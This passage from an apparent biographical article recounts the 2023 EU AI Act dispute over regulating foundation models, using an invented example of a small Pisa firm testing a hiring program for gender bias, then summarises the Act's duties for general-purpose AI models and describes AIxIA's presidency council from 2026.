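The dispute had already disrupted the negotiations between the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states. L'Indipendente's *La norma europea sull'intelligenza artificiale inizia a essere in dubbio* (2023) describes a technical meeting on 10 November at which the disagreement over foundation models became open, and adds that nobody seemed to agree on how to classify them. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* explains the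 two main views. One side wanted rules only for finished products on the market, while the other wanted them for the whole production chain and compared a foundation model to the wholesale part of a telephone network, which other companies use to sell services to the public.

An invented example shows what was at stake for a small company. A fifteen-person company in Pisa sells a program that ranks job applicants, using a language model rented from a large American supplier. To check the program for bias, the company gives it 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's on the other. The man ranks higher in 620 pairs and the woman in 380. If the names made no difference, each would rank higher about 500 times, so the program favours men.

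The company can remove names from the CVs, but the model may still infer an applicant's sex from other details, such as a women's football team. The company cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, and if the supplier changes the model next month, the test results may no longer hold. The company could ask for better information in its contract, but a customer of its size has little bargaining power. The signatories had this situation in mind.

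In the same example, the governments' argument implies that the rules should apply to the hiring program, because the danger comes from using the model to choose employees. A restaurant that uses the same model to describe its dishes creates almost no risk of this kind, and the supplier cannot test for every use its customers might invent.

Both sides were partly right, because only the company in Pisa can test how its program treats applicants, and only the supplier knows how it trained the model. The signatories accepted this division, since they wanted to move responsibility "also" to the makers without freeing smaller companies of it. The governments accepted that makers should publish information about their models. The two sides disagreed over whether the law should set the makers' duties and attach penalties from the start. The signatories had the better case on that point, because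 a small company gains little from a promise of information that nobody can enforce. But neither side had much direct evidence, as ChatGPT was only a year old.

Other groups took positions in the same few days, and the split was not simply between scientists and industry. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), a statement from a European forum on AI ethics, has the same date as the open letter but uses much harsher language. Its signatories were "shocked" by the position of France, Germany and Italy, which they thought served non-European interests. They also cited the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, as a supporter of regulating foundation models. The alliance's support gives some weight to the open letter's claim about smaller companies, although it does not show what each member thought.

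A day later, in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a group of technology industry associations objected that the proposed rules for foundation models and general-purpose AI had unclear and conflicting definitions. They also wanted the Act to stay neutral between technologies and base its requirements on risk, which was close to the three governments' view.

By comparison, the letter Poccianti signed is diplomatic. It asks Italy to "continue" working for clear rules, as if the government already supported them. It does not criticise the government or mention the joint paper.

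### What the AI Act requires

The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, less than two weeks after the letter, and the AI Act became law in 2024. The Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Their makers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

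These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine makers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Makers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Makers can sign a code of practice to help show that they are following the law, but the duties apply whether or not they sign.

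The outcome is close to what the signatories wanted. The company in Pisa now has a legal basis for expecting information from its supplier, although it remains responsible for its own program. There is no evidence that the letter caused this. The International Bar Association notes that Parliament and the Commission already supported stricter rules than France and Germany did, so the letter backed a position that already had strong support.

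### The presidency council from 2026

Poccianti returned to the group around the president when AIxIA next changed its leadership. According to AIxIA, members voted for a new board on 26 and 27 November 2025. The board took office on 1 January 2026 and elected Andrea Orlandini president at its first meeting. Orlandini is a senior researcher at the National Research Council who works on automated planning and on robots that interact with people. Greco, the outgoing president, had become rector of the University of Calabria.

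The board also chose Chiara Ghidini and Aniello Murano as vice-presidents, Gabriella Cortellessa as secretary and Roberto Micalizio as treasurer. Poccianti is the only one of the presidency council's six members without a specific office.

AIxIA calls this body the "Consiglio di Presidenza" in its press release. It is presumably the "Comitato di Presidenza" described in the association's statute, which only carries out board decisions that the board delegates to it. The secretary and treasurer are automatically members, and the board decides how many others to add and chooses them. Poccianti is therefore a member because the other board members chose him, not because a rule reserves a seat for former presidents.

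The council's six members may have more influence than this suggests, because they also sit on the board. A board meeting needs only five people to be valid, so they could hold one even if nobody else came.

Poccianti must be on the board to hold this position. He probably won his seat in the November vote, although the board can also add members. AIxIA's *Regolamento*, which supplements its statute, requires candidates to have paid their membership fees for at least three years and limits each voter to eleven names. A full board has sixteen seats, so the limit makes it harder for one group of voters to fill them all. Poccianti's current term runs until the end of 2027.

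The press release briefly profiles each officer. The other five profiles are mostly about research, teaching and scientific conferences. Poccianti's covers his career and adds that he has handled relations with companies and taught the public, schools and companies about the subject. It names no school, company or course and gives no dates, so some or all of this work may date from his presidency or earlier.

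This experience suits one of the new leadership's stated aims, to strengthen the link between theoretical research and practical uses of AI in Italian society and industry. Poccianti may have joined the council partly for that reason, but AIxIA does not explain the choice or give him a particular task.

There is no known talk, interview or course by Poccianti between 2022 and December 2026. AIxIA scheduled its AI Forum in Milan for 15 April 2026 and its annual conference in Perugia for 5 to 9 October. It also has a working group on economic paradigms and strategic reasoning. Its news page does not link Poccianti to any of these.
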